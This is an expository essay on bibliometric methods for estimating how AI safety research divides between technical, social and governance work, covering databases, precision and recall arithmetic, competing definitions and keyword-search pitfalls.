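# Estimating how AI safety research divides between technical, social and governance work by counting publications

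## What a count of publications can measure

AI safety research is work aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical research on making AI systems themselves safe, for instance by making them robust to unusual inputs, working out how they arrive at their outputs (interpretability), or aligning their behaviour with what people intend. Social research deals with AI's effects on people and groups, including fairness, ethics and societal harm. Governance research deals with the laws, policies and institutions that direct how people build and use AI. Funders and researchers who want to compare the sizes of these parts usually count publications, because papers are publicly recorded while staff time and budgets mostly are not.

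One prominent count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2025, in *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO put safety at about 2% of all research into AI, or some 45,000 articles released between 2018 and 2023. Safety research grew 312% over those years, but AI research as a whole was growing too, so the share stayed small. (It has probably risen since: the rounded country shares in ETO's *AI safety* table for 2019–2024, set against ETO's matching table for all AI research, imply something nearer 3%.)

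ETO did not divide the 45,000 articles into technical, social and governance work. It trained one classifier, a model that labels each paper as either about AI safety or not. The definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, though public policy research is less likely to qualify. Anyone who wants the split has to go back to the papers and count again, and the result will depend on which sources they use and how they find the papers.

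### The databases

A citation database is a searchable collection of records of scholarly works and the citations between them. Each record usually lists a work's title, abstract, authors, venue and year. Some records are not research papers. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, searched one database for titles containing the phrase "new editor in chief" and got 1,751 records. Most were presumably editorials, but the database had classified 74% of them as articles.

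Web of Science is the oldest of the large databases. It grew out of the Science Citation Index, which Eugene Garfield created in 1963 with 613 journals. According to *Editorial selection process*, published by its owner, Clarivate, in-house editors judge each journal against 28 criteria, 24 for quality and four for influence. The main database contains more than 22,000 journals and 101 million records, including conference papers and books, according to Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection* page.

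Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier launched in 2004, started with a wider range of journals, especially in the social sciences and humanities and in languages other than English. It too is selective, but an outside board of researchers makes the final choice. According to Elsevier's *Scopus Content*, only a third of the titles that people suggest each year meet the technical criteria, and the board accepts about half of those. IUB Library, a university library in Bangladesh, says Scopus has 102.6 million records.

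Google Scholar dates from the same year. Its software crawls the web and indexes any document with a seemingly academic structure (*Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus*, 2018). Its *Content Guidelines* accept technical reports, dissertations and preprints (papers posted before peer review) in all languages, and exclude news, book reviews and editorials. This breadth comes with weaker control over quality. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) tried all three databases for *AI safety*, an early attempt to measure the field. They found that Web of Science held few of the papers they wanted, while Google Scholar held many but of very uneven quality, with poor tools for exploring the results. They chose Scopus to design their searches.

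OpenAlex is the free alternative, and anyone can download all of it. The nonprofit OurResearch launched it in 2022, after Microsoft had retired a similar service, and built it partly on Microsoft's data. The paper that introduced it, *OpenAlex* (2022), counted about 209 million works, including articles, books, datasets and theses. By November 2025, Borrego and Urbano found 271.3 million, plus another 192 million records with poorer metadata that users can choose to include. They also found that 40% of the standard records had no abstract, which leaves a search or classifier little more than the title for identifying a work's subject.

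ETO's source is the Merged Academic Corpus, which holds over 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* lists five suppliers: OpenAlex, the commercial database The Lens, the preprint server arXiv, Semantic Scholar and Papers with Code. The same article often appears in several of these, so ETO's software compares titles, abstracts, references and other fields and merges matching records. Licensing terms prevent ETO from releasing the corpus, so outsiders can see the totals but cannot rerun the count. ETO applies its safety label only to articles with an English title or abstract. About 68% of the corpus has an English title and 41% an English abstract.

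### Effort and output

Research effort is the people, time and money that go into research, and output here means the papers that result. Discussions of the 2% figure tend to treat output as a measure of effort. ETO itself calls safety a small fraction of "overall research effort" in the United States and China, based on article counts. Semafor, reporting on an earlier edition with the same 2% figure in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, wrote that the numbers raised questions about "public and private sector priorities".

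A count of papers alone cannot show how research effort divides between subfields. Suppose two subfields have 100 full-time researchers each, and researchers in the first publish three papers a year each while those in the second publish one. The ratio of papers is then 3 to 1, although the ratio of effort is 1 to 1. Some effort also produces no paper at all. Juric and colleagues remarked that a considerable amount of interesting safety work stayed outside peer-reviewed outlets, in preprints, blog posts and blog comments. They added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. ETO adds that companies and militaries may never write up what they do, and that it has no way of knowing how much of this hidden research exists.

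A publication count can directly estimate only output, and "the true number" below means the true number of papers. That number depends on whether the person counting decides to treat think-tank reports and long blog posts as papers. Including them raises the true number, so every database that omits them holds a smaller share of the total.

### From papers to records

Three quantities determine how the count relates to the number of papers that exist in a subfield. Coverage is the fraction of the subfield's papers that the database contains. Recall is the fraction of the subfield's papers in the database that the search or classifier retrieves. Precision is the fraction of retrieved papers that belong to the subfield.

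Suppose a subfield has N papers. The database contains N × coverage of them, and the search finds N × coverage × recall. Those are the correct results, but the search also returns papers on other subjects. By the definition of precision, the correct results equal the records returned × precision. Setting the two expressions for the correct results equal and dividing by precision gives

records returned = true number × coverage × recall / precision

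The identity assumes one record per paper, so duplicates must count as wrong results, which lowers precision. Relevant papers missing from the database or the search results lower the count, and irrelevant papers raise it, so the total can be exactly right by accident. For example, with coverage of 0.9, recall of 0.8 and precision of 0.72, the number of records equals the number of relevant papers, even though 28% of the records are wrong and 28% of the relevant papers are missing.

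Borrego and Urbano report that Bordignon (2024) checked OpenAlex against the output of a French engineering school, École des Ponts, as listed in Web of Science, Scopus and the open archive HAL. OpenAlex retrieved 93% of the school's output, but 24% of the documents it returned for the school belonged to other institutions. The 93% combines coverage and recall, and the precision is 76%. Dividing 0.93 by 0.76 gives about 1.22, so on these figures a count of the records would overstate the school's output by 22%, even though OpenAlex missed about 7% of that output.

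Precision is the easiest of the three to check, because someone can read a sample of the results. Juric and colleagues did this and adjusted their searches until 90% of the results were relevant (they called this share purity). They gave no figure for recall. Measuring recall requires finding relevant papers that the search did not return. Recall also tends to fall as precision rises, because narrowing a query to exclude irrelevant papers usually excludes some relevant ones. Coverage is even harder to check, because the missing papers are not in the database and the checker needs a list from another source.

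ETO publishes two of the three measures for its safety classifier, a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on articles its staff labelled by hand. If those rates held across the corpus, the 45,000 articles would correspond to 45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798, or about 41,000 real safety articles among the English-language ones ETO holds. The true number is probably lower. ETO took some of the hand-labelled articles from conferences and workshops close to safety, where safety papers are more common than in AI research generally, and precision usually drops when the papers sought are rarer. For coverage, ETO offers only its belief that its sources hold the large majority of published research in English.

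### Comparing two subfields

The question of how the field divides is one of relative volume: the number of papers in one subfield as a ratio to another, or as a share of the whole. It is tempting to think that a comparison is safer than a total, on the grounds that whatever is wrong with the database is wrong for everybody. Writing the identity once for technical research and once for governance research, and dividing, shows when that holds:

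ratio of records = true ratio × (technical coverage / governance coverage) × (technical recall / governance recall) × (governance precision / technical precision)

If coverage, recall and precision are each the same for both subfields, the last three terms equal 1 and the ratio of records equals the true ratio, even if the totals are inaccurate. If they differ, the ratio is wrong unless the differences cancel out.

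An example in which every input is invented shows the size of the effect. A search returns 4,000 technical and 400 governance records, a ratio of 10 to 1.

| | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Records returned | 4,000 | 400 |
| Precision | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Correct records | 3,600 | 280 |
| Coverage | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Recall | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| True number of papers | about 6,430 | 1,400 |

The last row is the number of correct records divided by coverage × recall, which is 0.56 for technical research and 0.2 for governance. The true ratio of technical to governance papers is about 4.6 to 1. Governance makes up 9% of the two subfields' combined records but 18% of their papers.

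Coverage distorts the ratio most, doubling it. Unequal recall multiplies it by a further 1.4. The poorer precision of the governance search lowers it by a factor of about 0.78, because irrelevant papers inflate the governance count. Together these effects multiply the ratio by 2.2, which raises it from 4.6 to 10. Removing every irrelevant record by hand would leave 3,600 against 280, or nearly 13 to 1. That is even further from 4.6, because the irrelevant records were partly offsetting the other two errors.

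If the governance search had the same values as the technical search (0.8, 0.7 and 0.9), both totals would have been more than a third too low, but the ratio would still have been exactly 10 to 1. Technical and governance researchers tend to publish in different places and describe their work in different words, however, so the values are unlikely to be equal. It is up to whoever reports a ratio to show that the errors are similar or to estimate how much they differ.

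The same arithmetic applies to trends, which compare two years instead of two subfields. ETO's figure of 312% growth in safety research compares 2023 with 2018, and ETO warns that the most recent two years in its corpus may be materially incomplete. If the corpus covered a smaller share of publications from 2023 than from 2018 when ETO took its figures, and nothing else changed, the true growth was higher than 312%.

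Another weakness of a share such as the 2% is that it depends on which papers the total includes. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10% of AI research, concern medical uses of AI. Growth in such applied work lowers the safety share even if nobody leaves safety research. A narrower total can give a quite different share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. Over the whole period, 4.2% were safety papers, and the share rose to 8.3% in 2026. The study also used a different classifier and covered later years, so the choice of venues cannot explain all of the difference from ETO's 2%. A direct ratio of technical to governance papers does not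 depend on the total, but it is still affected by unequal errors in the two counts.

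## Where technical, social and governance research are divided

Before anyone can measure the coverage or recall of a count of governance research, they have to decide which papers are governance research, and there is no standard way to do that. ETO points out that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading research repositories, so ETO had to write its own definition. Other groups that counted the field did the same, and their definitions differ enough that whole subjects can fall in different parts of the field, or outside it, depending on which definition is used.

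Three invented papers illustrate the definitions given at the start. The social research paper proposes a fairness metric, a measure of whether a lending model wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than applicants from another. The governance paper is a law article arguing that the developer of an AI system, rather than the company using it, should be liable when the system injures someone. The technical paper presents an interpretability method for tracing which internal parts of a language model produced a given answer.

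### Five schemes

Juric and colleagues divided AI safety into technical safety, ethics and policy. They split technical safety into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring, understanding and controlling it while it runs). They put fairness under specification, next to value alignment, and interpretability under assurance. Ethics then covers moral responsibility and benefit to humans, and policy covers how to set up legal and governance systems. The liability article belongs under policy by this definition, but their search would find it only if it contained the phrase "AI policy" or "AI governance".

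ETO labels a paper as safety research only if it focuses on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with minimal harmful side effects, in real-world use. The label covers work on alignment, on monitoring and control, and on putting a specific, defined conception of fairness into practice, but not theoretical and normative arguments about what fairness or ethics should consist of. In ETO's example, an article on how to make a system follow utilitarian values probably qualifies, but an article arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory for AI developers to adopt probably does not. The fairness metric therefore counts as safety research if the paper is mainly about measuring bias and not about what fairness ought to mean.

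ETO's rules also leave out less direct effects, such as the possibility that widespread use of AI destabilises some kinds of government. Much social research is about such effects. An intervention that changes how a deployed system behaves can qualify, and ETO lists training and best practices for developers alongside governance interventions. Policy research is less likely to qualify, because it usually tries to change other people's incentives instead of showing directly how to build or deploy a safe system. An article about liability is almost entirely about incentives, so it probably doesn't qualify. ETO also applies the safety label only to articles that a separate model has already tagged as AI research, and that model was trained on the subject tags of arXiv papers, few of which are about law.

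The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where ETO is based, defined AI safety more narrowly in 2022. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one. CSET describes AI safety as primarily technical research and explicitly separates it from legal, political and social research. The paper's three areas don't include fairness, but CSET says they are not a complete list, so the omission doesn't show that CSET considers fairness outside safety. Like Juric and colleagues, CSET drew on a 2018 classification by safety researchers at DeepMind, but the two treated fairness differently.

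The 2026 study of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS used four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and a class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. Only the first counts as safety. It centres on advanced systems and misalignment, and has 17 subdomains, one of which is policy and governance.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into safety and ethics. They counted governance as part of ethics, along with regulation, accountability, privacy and fairness. They scored each paper by counting its matches with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and dividing the safety matches by the total. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between means mixed.

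| Scheme | Categories | Fairness metric | Liability article | Interpretability method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Technical, ethics, policy | Technical | Policy | Technical |
| ETO | Safety or not safety | Safety | Probably not safety | Safety |
| CSET | Three technical areas | Not included | Not included | Technical |
| 2026 conference study | Safety and three other classes | Not safety | Safety only if about advanced AI | Safety or explainable AI |
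| Roytburg and Miller | Safety, ethics, mixed | Ethics | Ethics | Safety or mixed |

The interpretability method is the most stable of the three papers, but even its place is not certain. In the conference study it could land in the explainable AI class, which is outside safety, if the abstract talks about explaining predictions to users. Under Roytburg and Miller's rule it becomes mixed as soon as the abstract contains "transparency", which is on the ethics list. (The phrase "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so a paper that uses it contains a keyword from each.)

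A fairness metric can reasonably be classified as technical or social. It is technical if papers are classified by what they contribute, since it is a formula that an engineer can compute. It is social if they are classified by the harm they address, which here is discrimination. Most interpretability papers and most articles about law fall in the same category under either rule. A count therefore needs one rule for the technical–social border, stated in advance, and the choice of rule matters most for the large body of mathematical work on fairness.

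### Whether fairness and ethics belong in AI safety

Researchers also disagree about whether AI safety includes fairness. Roytburg and Miller trace the safety tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on superintelligent AI as a threat to human existence, and to a 2016 paper that turned such worries into a list of engineering problems. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, with an emphasis on harms already happening.

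ETO's definition gives a good reason to include fairness. ETO assumes that the designers of a credit-scoring model don't intend it to discriminate illegally, just as the designers of a self-driving car don't intend it to kill people. A model that discriminates has therefore failed at its intended function, and safety research exists to prevent such failures. Safety and ethics researchers also work on some of the same problems. Roytburg and Miller point out that interpretability research in safety and transparency research in ethics both address models whose workings nobody can see.

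Critics of the safety tradition also make a political argument, that its focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them from marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. These critics have reason to care about the definition of "AI safety", because a funder who excludes fairness from it may also exclude fairness from the AI safety budget.

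One reason to keep technical work apart from social and governance work is that an unfair model may be doing exactly what its owner asked. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict repayment from its past loans, which reflect decades of discrimination. The model can be accurate and reliable and still pass the discrimination on. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame a social system that encodes old inequalities. If the ethics researchers are right, the remedy may be regulation or giving the affected people a say in the design, and a researcher who knows how to specify objectives has no special expertise in either.

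Roytburg and Miller also describe the scoping argument that it is hard to turn calls for justice or inclusivity into changes to a model's architecture or training. This is some reason not to count normative ethics as safety research, but a much weaker reason to exclude fairness metrics, which are formally defined. ETO draws the line in about the same place, including implementations of a defined fairness standard and excluding arguments over what the standard should be.

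Some researchers take a middle position. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) puts fairness in a final group of topics "less associated with" safety but still relevant to it, and covers them only briefly.

A count can leave the dispute open by reporting fairness on a separate line, so that readers can include it or not. Merging it into either side would build one answer to the dispute into the numbers. Someone worried about losing control of advanced AI learns little from a total that includes a lot of work on lending bias, and ETO concedes that its figures may describe a different body of research from the one such a reader has in mind. Someone worried about discrimination has the opposite problem with the conference study's safety total.

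### Whether safety and ethics researchers form separate communities

If the two groups have separate conferences and vocabularies, a database or search could easily capture one better than the other. Roytburg and Miller looked for a separation between the groups by linking authors who had written a paper together. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set and reported that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same group. This was well above the share in networks where they shuffled the labels or the links at random.

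Some of that similarity comes from the method. An author's label depends on their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to share a label. Someone whose papers are all pure safety cannot have written one with someone whose papers are all pure ethics. Any link between the two sides must therefore involve someone with work in both, and these mixed authors make up 51% of the network. The published rates for each side (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) combine to exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to one side or the other. Shuffling the labels removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper, so the comparison with shuffled networks cannot show how much of the 83.1% is due to shared papers.

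Their other measures suggest a modest gap. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are randomly shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected this closely, so a typical ethics researcher is slightly closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two sides, with the best-connected 5% of authors accounting for 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The figure is 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration would exist whatever the authors worked on.

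Safety and ethics researchers probably collaborate less with each other than within their own groups. The evidence that they form two closed communities is weaker than it looks from the 83.1% figure. It comes from machine learning and language-processing conferences plus three specialist ones, so it provides very little information about governance researchers who publish in law or political science journals.

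### How well people agree on the labels

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety or not. To test whether different people would apply the definition in the same way, other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles using the same written rules. The two labels matched 75% of the time.

Even 75% may flatter the result, because two people who label at random will often agree by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

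kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each person says yes. If both say yes to a share p of the articles, they agree by chance on p² + (1 − p)² of them, where p² is the share to which both say yes and (1 − p)² is the share to which both say no.

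Suppose two people label 200 articles, each marks 60 as safety, and they agree on 150 of the 200 (75%). By chance alone, they would both say yes to 18 articles and no to 98, for 116 agreements (58%). Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40. Most of their agreement, 115 of the 150 articles, is on articles that neither marked as safety. Both marked 35 articles as safety and at least one marked 85, so they agreed on only 41% of the articles that matter for the count.

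ETO gives the overall agreement but not the share of the 256 articles that each reader marked as safety, and kappa depends heavily on that share:

| Share each reader marks as safety | Chance agreement | Kappa when observed agreement is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.22 |
| 15% | 74.5% | 0.02 |

So ETO's readers did moderately well at best, and possibly not much better than chance. But kappa is a harsh measure when one label is rare, since a few disagreements can then bring it close to zero. ETO also drew its articles from a pool it had chosen as potentially related to safety, which is likely to contain more borderline cases than AI research in general. Raw agreement would probably be well above 75% across all AI research, where most papers obviously have nothing to do with safety.

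The disagreement also affects how to interpret the precision and recall of ETO's classifier, because both are calculated as if the staff labels were correct. A second reader would have agreed with the classifier on some of the articles counted as mistakes, and disagreed with it on some counted as correct.

Roytburg and Miller report much better agreement, a kappa of 0.925 between two people who each checked 120 decisions. But they also report that the two checkers agreed on 111 of the 120, which is 0.925, so the figure is raw agreement, not kappa. If each checker accepted about half the papers, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high. However, the checkers judged only whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics research at all. Keyword matches alone determined whether it was classed as safety, ethics or mixed.

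ETO tested only whether an article was about safety, so its test has the same limit for anyone interested in the split. Two readers could agree that a paper on fairness belongs in the field but disagree about whether it is technical or social.

### What the share is a share of

Leaving a subject out of the definition of the field also removes its papers from the total, which raises the share of every remaining subject. The table applies five rules to an invented collection of 1,000 papers: 550 on robustness, interpretability and alignment, 250 on fairness metrics and methods, 100 on ethics and social effects, and 100 on law and policy. The last four rules are loosely modelled on the schemes above.

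| Rule | Papers in the total | Technical share | Governance share | Technical to governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness is social | 1,000 | 55% | 10% | 5.5 to 1 |
| Fairness is technical (as in Juric and colleagues) | 1,000 | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| Fairness and ethics are outside (as in the conference study) | 650 | 85% | 15% | 5.5 to 1 |
| Fairness is technical; ethics and 80 of the policy papers are outside (close to ETO) | 820 | 98% | 2% | 40 to 1 |
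| Only robustness, interpretability and alignment count (close to CSET) | 550 | 100% | 0% | None |

Every row is based on the same papers. Excluding fairness and ethics from the field raises the governance share from 10% to 15%, even though the number of governance papers stays the same. The ratio of technical to governance papers changes only when fairness papers are counted as technical or policy papers are excluded.

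The choice of venues changes the total in the same way. Roytburg and Miller's collection is almost evenly split, with 44.6% pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. Two of their twelve conferences specialise in ethics, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), and supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. If all 1,349 are pure ethics papers, leaving out both conferences would cut the ethics share to 32%. However, the collection probably misses more ethics papers than safety papers, which would understate the ethics share. When Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on papers whose field they already knew, the lists caught 91% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers. The test papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so the true rates may well be lower for both.

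### The AGILE Index's 14%

The highest published figure for governance comes from *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which rates 40 countries on how they govern AI. It puts governance at about 14% of all AI publications in 2024, up from 10.4% in 2020. ETO estimates that all of AI safety is about 2% of AI research, so governance research would be several times larger than AI safety research, which is supposed to include it.

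The definitions explain most of the conflict. Zeng and colleagues used DBLP, a computer science bibliography. They counted a publication as AI research if it appeared in an AI journal or conference, or if its title contained a term such as "neural networks". They counted these publications as governance research if their titles contained a word or phrase from another list. Their examples from that list are "for human", "transparency" and "privacy".

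Under this rule, a new algorithm for training a model on encrypted medical records is governance research if its title contains the word "privacy". Juric and colleagues would classify the same paper as technical safety, and under Roytburg and Miller's definitions it would be ethics. ETO would probably leave it out, since its rules exclude most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. The interpretability method is governance research if its title contains "transparency". The liability article, which is about governance in any ordinary sense, would count only if DBLP included it and its title contained one of the listed terms.

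Zeng and colleagues count publications on safety and security as a separate indicator, so their 14% is not governance's share of AI safety research either. Nor is the trend easy to interpret. It shows that words on the list have become more common in the titles of AI papers, which could reflect more work on privacy techniques as easily as more work on law and institutions. (They also give 14.4% for 2025, but their data stop in March of that year.)

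The conference study classified 26 of 55,794 papers, or about 0.05%, as policy and governance. The AGILE figure is roughly 300 times larger, which shows how much the definition and choice of venues can change the result. The conference study counted only governance work related to advanced AI, and machine learning conferences are an unlikely place to publish policy research. Neither percentage is a usable estimate of how much governance research exists.

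## Finding papers with keyword searches

Citation databases don't mark which papers are governance research, so anyone counting them has to search for words that governance papers are likely to contain. Two people can choose different words and arrive at very different counts, even if they define governance research the same way.

### Building a query

A keyword search starts with a list of terms for each subfield. For governance, these might include "AI policy", "regulation" and "liability". Terms often come from surveys of the field, as Roytburg and Miller's did, but they can also come from the database itself. Lu, Tang and Zhou (2023) used the database in *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* to find research on AI as a whole. They searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence", ranked the keywords on the resulting records by frequency, and reviewed every keyword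 that appeared at least 200 times. They kept 196.

The next step is to combine the terms. OR widens a search, AND narrows it and NOT excludes a term, as in this query:

`("artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning") AND (liability OR regulation)`

This query should find the law article on liability from the previous section, but it will also find papers that use machine learning to study gene regulation. Excluding the word "gene" removes those papers, along with any article on who is liable when AI used in gene therapy fails. Scopus applies OR before AND, while many other search systems do the opposite, so the same query can return different records elsewhere if the brackets are left out.

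The searcher then chooses the years and the parts of the record to search. In Scopus, the code TITLE-ABS-KEY limits a search to titles, abstracts and keywords. Without a code, Scopus searches all fields, which according to Elsevier's *How can I best use the Advanced search?* include authors' names, journal titles and reference lists. A paper can therefore match a phrase that appears only in the title of a work it cites.

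Finally, the searcher reads a random sample of the results to estimate precision, revises the query if too many are irrelevant, and repeats this until the results are good enough to count. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 18 of 20 papers are relevant, the estimated precision is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the sample) runs from 70% to 97%. Méndez Isla, Mauro and Kozlowski (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research*, compared four ways of finding papers that combine neuroscience and computer science, and read 522 papers for each. At 90% precision, a sample of that size gives an interval that extends less than three percentage points either side of the estimate. They also wrote their rules for relevance using one set of samples and measured precision on a new set, so they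 did not test the rules on the papers that had shaped them.

The choice of search terms can greatly change the total. Lu and colleagues got 95,835 records from 2013 to 2022 by searching for "artificial intelligence" alone. A fuller query from an earlier study, with terms such as "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning", returned 662,844, even though they ran it on a smaller part of Web of Science. Many papers name a method without mentioning artificial intelligence. *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) gives the example of "random forest", a common machine learning method. Adding Lu and colleagues' own terms raised the total to about 2.49 million, but they expected many of these papers to be irrelevant and planned to sort them further.

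### Thirteen queries from 2020

Juric and colleagues used keyword searches to find papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas of AI safety: ethics, policy, robustness, explainability and interpretability, fairness, value alignment, reward hacking, interruptibility, safe exploration, distributional shift and privacy. They collected the data on 26 January 2020. They tuned the queries to 90% purity (their term for precision) on Scopus, then reused them on Web of Science and Google Scholar.

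Their appendix lists thirteen queries, because explainability and interpretability have one each and there is a general query for "AI safety" or "safe AI". These five show how much the queries vary in breadth:

| Topic | Query |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | `("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence"` |
| Adversarial robustness | `"adversarial examples"` |
| Fairness | `("AI" OR "algorithmic") AND ("bias" OR "fairness" OR "discrimination") AND "ethics"` |
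| Ethics | `"AI ethics" OR "machine ethics" OR "friendly AI" OR "good AI"`, or terms for superintelligence and existential risk |
| Policy | `"AI policy" OR "AI governance"` |

Juric and colleagues found that work on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010. There was little work on AI policy until 2018, but it then grew strongly for two years. In technical research, interpretability and explainability accounted for most of the growth. Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) and value alignment also grew strongly, though value alignment started from a lower base. Fairness and privacy grew only slightly.

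They charted these trends as papers per year and did not print totals for each topic, so their paper gives no ratio of technical to policy research. Their ranking of journals comes closest. The top five journals for technical safety published 1,039 of the papers they found, and the top five for ethics published a little over 100. They didn't rank policy journals because there were too few papers.

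### What the technical searches caught

The technical journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), followed by *IEEE Access*, *Neurocomputing*, *Information Sciences* and *Applied Soft Computing*. These journals publish all kinds of applied machine learning. The most frequent keywords for tools and techniques included classification (2,089), forecasting (1,289), decision trees (1,017) and fuzzy systems (929), which use degrees of truth instead of only true or false. A search for machine learning in general would probably produce much the same list.

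The interpretability query could easily have matched such papers, because Juric and colleagues ran every query except the one for privacy on all fields. Under Scopus's rules, a paper that calls its sales forecasts "interpretable" matches if it also cites anything from the journal *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. The term "AI" causes a similar problem because Ai is also a Chinese surname. A medical article that discusses bias and ethics could match the fairness query just by citing someone called Ai.

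However, some of the work on fuzzy systems and decision trees probably does belong under interpretability. Juric and colleagues describe decision trees as more transparent than deep learning, and *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* found that about a third of contributions to explainable AI came from the fuzzy logic community. Checking a separate sample of results from the interpretability query would show how many were about interpretability, but Juric and colleagues reported neither the size of their samples nor the share of relevant results for each query. Their technical results probably include a good deal of general machine learning, so it is unsafe to count them all as safety research.

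### The "severe lack" of policy research

Juric and colleagues' best-known conclusion about governance is that there is "a severe lack of research into concrete policies regarding AI". Later in the paper they explain that many papers discuss AI governance but few make concrete policy suggestions. This judgement about the papers' content may be right, but a count cannot support it, because an article that drafts a law and one that merely calls for a law each count as one paper.

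Juric and colleagues also claim that the volume of governance research was very small, based on a search for two exact phrases, "AI policy" and "AI governance". The six works they cite as surveys of AI policy allow a small test of this search. Only one, Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: A Research Agenda", has either phrase in its title. The others include "Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence" and "Transparency and Algorithmic Governance". Some of these five may have matched through their abstracts, keywords or references, so the search's recall was not necessarily as low as one in six. But the vocabulary varies widely even in this short list of policy research.

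Tuning the queries for purity alone makes this problem worse. "Regulation", "law" and "accountability" all have common uses outside AI governance, so someone who aims for 90% purity without measuring recall has reason to leave them out. "Adversarial examples" is a technical term that few people use for anything else, so searching for that one phrase can achieve high purity and reasonable recall. Juric and colleagues dropped some topics, including verifiability, because they could not find queries that gave pure and relevant results.

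Other errors could have made the policy count too high. Because the search covered reference lists, a technical paper that cited Dafoe's agenda could count as policy research. The 90% figure applies only to Scopus, and the same query may be much less precise on Google Scholar, which has a wider mix of documents.

The sudden growth from 2018 is hard to interpret for the same reason. A lawyer writing in 2010 about liability for self-driving cars had little reason to use the phrase "AI policy", so part of the growth may be existing kinds of work under a new name. The searches show only that few papers used two particular phrases before 2018. They don't establish that governance research was much smaller than technical research in 2019, though it may well have been.

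### Searching only for "AI safety"

A more recent count avoids separate queries altogether. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI". This is the same as Juric and colleagues' general query, except that Azmi and colleagues, who are based at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, searched only titles, abstracts and keywords. They analysed 608 records from 1995 to June 2025, of which 81.58% date from 2021 or later. (They describe the 608 as the "most cited" publications and do not say how many others the search returned.)

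Only 266 of these records date from 2018 to 2023, while ETO counted some 45,000 safety articles for the same period, about 170 times as many. ETO's corpus is bigger than Scopus, but most of the difference must come from the search terms, because papers on robustness, explainability or bias often don't contain the phrase "AI safety".

Even a narrow search phrase can return irrelevant papers. One of the twenty most cited papers in Azmi and colleagues' set presents the Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI). The paper is about explainability, but the framework's name alone would have matched the search, since Scopus ignores hyphens in ordinary searches, according to Elsevier's *Search Tips*. Another of the twenty papers reviews machine learning methods for managing aircraft batteries. The set also contains 28 conference reviews, notes, editorials, letters and corrections,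 although Azmi and colleagues intended to keep only original, peer-reviewed work.

Azmi and colleagues conclude that the field is heavily technical. About 67% of the subject labels on their 608 records are in computer science, engineering or mathematics, and about 13.6% are in the social sciences, arts and humanities. They report these figures as percentages of papers, but one record can have several labels. Of the 608 records, 455 (75%) have the computer science label and 77 (13%) have the social sciences label.

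The labels also describe the journal or conference, and the paper may be about something else. The most cited record in the set, "Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits", is about governance but appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Searching for "AI safety" probably also favours technical research, since a law article on AI liability may not use the phrase. Azmi and colleagues' figures show which kinds of venue publish papers that use the phrase, but the division between technical and governance research could be quite different.

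### Why keyword clusters are not shares of effort

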